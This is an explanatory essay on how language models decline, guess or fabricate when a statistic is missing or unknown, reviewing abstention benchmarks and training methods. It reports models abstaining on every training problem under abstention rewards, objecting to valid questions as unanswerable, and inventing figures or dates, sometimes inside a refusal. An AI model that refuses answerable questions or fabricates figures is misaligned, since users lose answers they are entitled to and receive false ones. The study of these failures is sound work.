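"There is no unemployment rate for October 2025" is a factual claim, and a model needs evidence that the shutdown stopped the survey to make it. The same claim about November would be fabricated, and the user might stop looking for a figure that a search would find. Without searching, a model whose training data end before October 2025 has no information about the gap, so it can honestly answer only "I don't know."

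Of the possible responses, an estimate requires the most knowledge. To estimate a county's rate from those of its neighbours, a model must detect that the county's own rate is missing, recall real rates for the neighbours, and assess how well those rates predict the county's.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models could distinguish questions that have no answer from questions that were too hard for them. Some of the 3,500 or so questions had no single right answer, because they were subjective, ambiguous or missing necessary information. The others had one but were difficult, and included olympiad mathematics and research questions that normally take several searches, which the models had to answer from memory. A model could answer, reply that the question was at fault, or reply that it was too hard.

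The researchers scored the last two replies with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that is high only if a model gives the reply in most of the cases where it applies and seldom in others. These are some of the scores on factual questions:

| Model | Recognises questions with no answer | Recognises its own limits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 |
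| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 |

A model can score badly in the right-hand column by answering wrongly or by objecting to a valid question. One question was which joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague or unverifiable. Similarly, a model that doesn't know the rate for Van Buren County might wrongly say that the government doesn't publish rates for such small places.

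Training in reasoning sometimes made this worse. On mathematics, the reasoning version of the largest Qwen3 model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (80.0% against 78.9%), but it scored 0.0 for recognising its own limits, while the ordinary version scored 84.8. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to solve problems learn to treat problems as solvable and to attribute failures to the question.

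None of these questions asked for a missing statistic, and that case is probably harder. A request for the missing October 2025 unemployment rate looks just like a request for September's, whereas the test's question about what people born deaf hear when they think is visibly unusual.

### Learning from examples

It is easy to make a model abstain, but difficult to make it abstain only when it should. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) reports that adding a fixed vector to the hidden states of two open models made them abstain in 96% of cases.

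In a 2023 method called R-Tuning, researchers asked a model questions with known answers. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to express certainty about the questions it had got right and uncertainty about the rest.

The sorting would be less reliable for statistics. If a model guesses among 15 plausible county rates, it will get about one in 15 right by luck, and the method will then train it to express certainty about those guesses. The labels also fit only the model that produced them. A stronger model trained on the same examples would learn to express doubt about figures it can give correctly.

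Fine-tuning a model on answers it doesn't know can teach it to guess. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. It learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about things it had known before. One plausible reason is that each unfamiliar example trains the model to state something it has no record of. If a developer writes an example answer that gives Van Buren County's rate as 3.6%, a model that never retained the rate may mainly learn to answer such questions with a number. The study used questions about named people, places and works, so we can only infer that its findings apply to statistics.

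### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning needs no such labels, because it scores the model's own answers. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so a guess has a positive expected reward only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

Ren and colleagues used similar rewards to teach the difference between "I don't know" and "there is no answer". They rewrote mathematics problems, making some too hard for the model and removing necessary information from others. The model earned 1 point for a right answer or for correctly identifying an altered problem as too hard or unanswerable. It earned 0 for saying it couldn't solve an ordinary problem. It lost a point for calling an ordinary problem unanswerable, as it did for a wrong answer. This penalty is sensible because a claim that no figure exists can be as false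 as an invented figure.

On factual questions, this training raised a small Qwen3 model's score for recognising its own limits from 7.6 to 20.7, and a larger one's from 35.6 to 54.1, with no loss of accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used only answerable problems, lowered the small model's score to 1.7 and cut its score for recognising mathematics problems with no answer from 68.6 to 21.4. These results support the second view, because the same model became better or worse at admitting ignorance depending on what training rewarded. But 20.7 is a low score, and training on mathematics evidently carries over only partly to factual questions.

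### Training that doesn't collapse into silence

Rewards for abstaining can work too well. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and $c$ points for an abstention, with $c$ between 0 and 1. In this scheme $c$ is also the threshold for guessing, because an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns more than an abstention only if $p > c$. (TruthRL's rewards amount to $c = 0.5$.)

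A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights trained this way, with $c = 0.4$, ended up abstaining on every training problem. Early on, the model fails most problems, so abstaining earns more reward than trying. As it abstains more, it attempts fewer problems and soon has hardly any successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the pressure on the model to change shrinks towards zero as one kind of outcome becomes dominant.

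Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each problem:

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

Here $p_S$ is the probability that the model succeeds and $p_E$ is the probability that it makes an error. The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the first term heavily penalizes a model that never succeeds.

In practice, the method gives rare successes more weight. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times with $c = 0.4$, succeeds once and abstains 15 times. With the plain reward, the success counts 2.5 times as much as an abstention (1 against 0.4). In GracefulRL it counts

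$$\frac{0.6}{1} + \frac{0.4}{16} = 0.625$$

against 0.4/16 = 0.025 for each abstention, or 25 times as much. If half the attempts had succeeded, it would count only four times as much. With this change, the model that had collapsed got 21% of problems right and abstained on 58%.

Arora and colleagues also trained each model at five levels of caution at once, adding a matching instruction to every problem. The most cautious instruction, for $c = 0.8$, was to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". With this instruction, a model with 4 billion weights gave wrong answers to 8.9% of problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.1% when it was instructed always to attempt an answer. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the cautious instruction.

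This is a large improvement, and it qualifies the earlier finding that models mostly ignore penalties stated in the prompt. A model can apparently learn to follow such instructions if training rewards it for doing so.

The careful model must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems, and at most two thirds of the answers it did give were right. That falls short of the 80% that its reward implies. The formula may be partly responsible. If each attempt at a question has a probability $q$ of being right, and $q$ is below $c$, the formula is at its maximum when the model attempts the question this share of the time:

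$$\frac{1-c}{1-q}$$

For a county rate that a model could guess correctly one time in 20, with $c = 0.8$, that share is 0.2/0.95, or 21%. So even an ideally trained model would write a figure in about a fifth of its replies. Actual training may do better, because the model attempts each question only a limited number of times. If every attempt is wrong, the first term has no effect and training only discourages errors.

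The answers to these problems are mostly numbers, but the model calculates them instead of recalling them. In the examples that Arora and colleagues give, the model abstained after running short of time, failing to recall a technique or finding a mistake in its working. A model that simply recalls a county's unemployment rate has no working in which it could find such a mistake.

The best evidence that the training extends beyond mathematics comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of questions that models should decline, on subjects including history, geography and medicine. The paper had found that training in reasoning makes models worse at declining. On its questions, the model's F1 score for abstention rose from 0.47 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.68 with the most cautious one. Qwen's standard version of the same model, trained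 to follow instructions, scored 0.59. Arora and colleagues describe the result as a hint of wider generalization, which seems right, but it doesn't establish that the model would recognise a missing statistic.

### Invented things and rare ones

Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench, the test built on invented terms and entities, covers models that have had no special training of this kind. For invented events, works and places, these were the shares of replies that didn't abstain when the researchers asked whether the thing existed and when they asked for a date, the closest parallel to a request for a figure:

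| Model | Asked whether it exists | Asked for a date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 4% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 77% |

The larger Llama and Qwen models supplied dates for invented events far more often than the smaller ones. Most of the models did much better when asked directly whether the event existed. It may help, then, to ask a model whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a rate for October 2025 before asking what the rate was. This suggestion extrapolates from invented events to missing statistics, and the order of questions would apparently have made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

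Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied dates for 2% of invented technical terms, compared with 33% of invented events, works and places. An event must have happened at some time, but few people would expect a date for a term like "pericline circuit". Official statistics are like events in this way, because anyone who knows that the unemployment rate comes out every month will expect a figure for October.

Jung and Gonen also compared how models abstained when asked about invented things, rare real things (at most 15 appearances in their reference corpus) and common things (at least 500). For invented and rare things, most models abstained in similar ways, for example by expressing uncertainty or asking for context. For common things, they more often accepted that the thing existed but replied that it had no such date or place.

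That last kind of reply is close to what a model should say about the national unemployment rate for October 2025, which is a missing value in a familiar series. Models can evidently produce such replies, but the study didn't check whether they were true. For an obscure county, the similarity between rare and invented things is a problem, because the model may treat a county with an official rate much like one that doesn't exist. "I don't know" would therefore be a safer reply than "no such figure exists".

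### Current models

The most recent results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of the firm's 3,000-question factual test. It measures hallucinations as a share of the questions a model didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate among leading models, at 4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released a few weeks later, had a rate of 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

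The gap is smaller when counted in wrong answers per question, and the two models also differ in how much they know. The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it is possible to work out roughly how each model did:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | at most 48 | 2 to 4 |
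| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 59 | about 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | probably 66 or more | probably 20 or fewer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 69% | 68 | about 22 |

Gemini 4 Argon did not have one of the three best net scores, the lowest of which was 46, and this limits how accurate it could have been. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so it should have beaten the 66% that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved in October.

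Gemini 4 Argon rarely gave a wrong answer, but it also answered fewer questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon is better evidence that a model can combine wide knowledge with restraint. Per hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon would score higher than Claude Fable 5.1 if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer had more than about half a point deducted.

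GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% and GPT-6 Astra's 51% in September come from different tests, because the October revision removed questions that had become too easy. The increase therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models have begun to guess more.

The firm now also rewards restraint in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% of the index and a separate component for a low hallucination rate at 5%. For a model that gets 60% of the questions right and 8% wrong, an extra guess raises the index only if it has more than a 62.5% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues called for this kind of change to prominent leaderboards, although the test doesn't state the weights in its questions the way an open rubric would.

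Some AA-Omniscience questions ask for numbers, such as the heating value of coal coke, but the published rates combine them with questions about names, laws and software, so they can't show whether a model that readily abstains on names still invents figures. All the questions also have answers, so the test can measure whether a model says "I don't know" but not whether it recognises that a figure doesn't exist.

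### When the right answer disappears

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to that of a missing figure. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about findings from Arctic research and gave eight recent models two versions of each. One version offered the right answer, three wrong ones and the option to abstain. The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice.

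On average, models abstained only 5 percentage points more often when the right answer was missing. Overall abstention rates varied far more between models. The shares of right and wrong answers below are approximations derived from the study's overall scores.

| Model | Right answer offered: right | Right answer offered: wrong | Right answer offered: abstained | Right answer removed: abstained |
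|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 2% |

ChatGPT Astra seems to have been good at abstaining when it was likely to be wrong, since more than 90% of the answers it gave were correct when the options included a correct one. But it was much worse at abstaining when no option was correct. If it had reliably recalled the findings behind its correct answers, it should have abstained on those questions once the correct option was removed. That would have raised its abstention rate by about 34 points, but the rate rose by 11. In many cases it had probably picked the most plausible option, and when that option was removed, it picked the next most plausible.

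Many of the models' abstentions therefore seem to mean "I don't know" rather than "none of these is right". The researchers made some of the wrong options by changing a number, but they report only one set of rates for all question types. No Arctic expert reviewed the questions, so a few may be flawed in ways that made abstaining reasonable. A model that writes a statistic in conversation has no options to compare and no abstention option showing that it can decline.

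### What caution costs

A model that abstains more often will usually withhold some answers that would have been right. In the Arctic test, ChatGPT Astra gave about 24 fewer right answers per hundred questions than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and about 39 fewer wrong ones. Astra is much the better choice for someone who intends to print the figures. Someone who will check every figure might prefer Sol, because a wrong figure would waste a few minutes and a right one might save them a search.

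The same pattern appeared in PhantomBench. The three models that most reliably abstained on invented things, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones. Part of their apparent skill was therefore a general reluctance to answer. (In one experiment by Arora and colleagues, a reward for playing safe in the game Minesweeper raised the success rate from 67% to 77%. Careful moves keep that game winnable, but declining to state a figure doesn't bring a model any closer to knowing it.)

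Caution can also suppress useful estimates. None of the training methods described here separately rewards an honest estimate. If the grader requires an exact match, "probably about 3.9%, judging by nearby counties" counts as an error when the true rate is 3.6%, and the model learns to withhold the estimate. If the grader accepts approximate figures, a bare "3.9%" gets the same score, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to say that it is estimating. To teach the third honest reply, a developer would have to reward the model for labelling the number as an estimate as well as for the number itself. The Winkler score could reward a well-judged range, but the developer would also need a way to check that the model had no record of the actual figure and that the neighbouring rates it cited were real.

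That check is necessary because a model can abstain and still fabricate in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that had been counted as abstentions. In 23 of them the model also made specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 contained something false or non-existent. The sample is small and concerns invented terms and entities, but something similar could happen with a statistic. A model might decline to give an unemployment rate for Van Buren County and then make up one for Tennessee. A test that records only whether the model declined would count this as a success, and a reader who had just seen the model decline to give the county rate would have little reason to doubt the state one.
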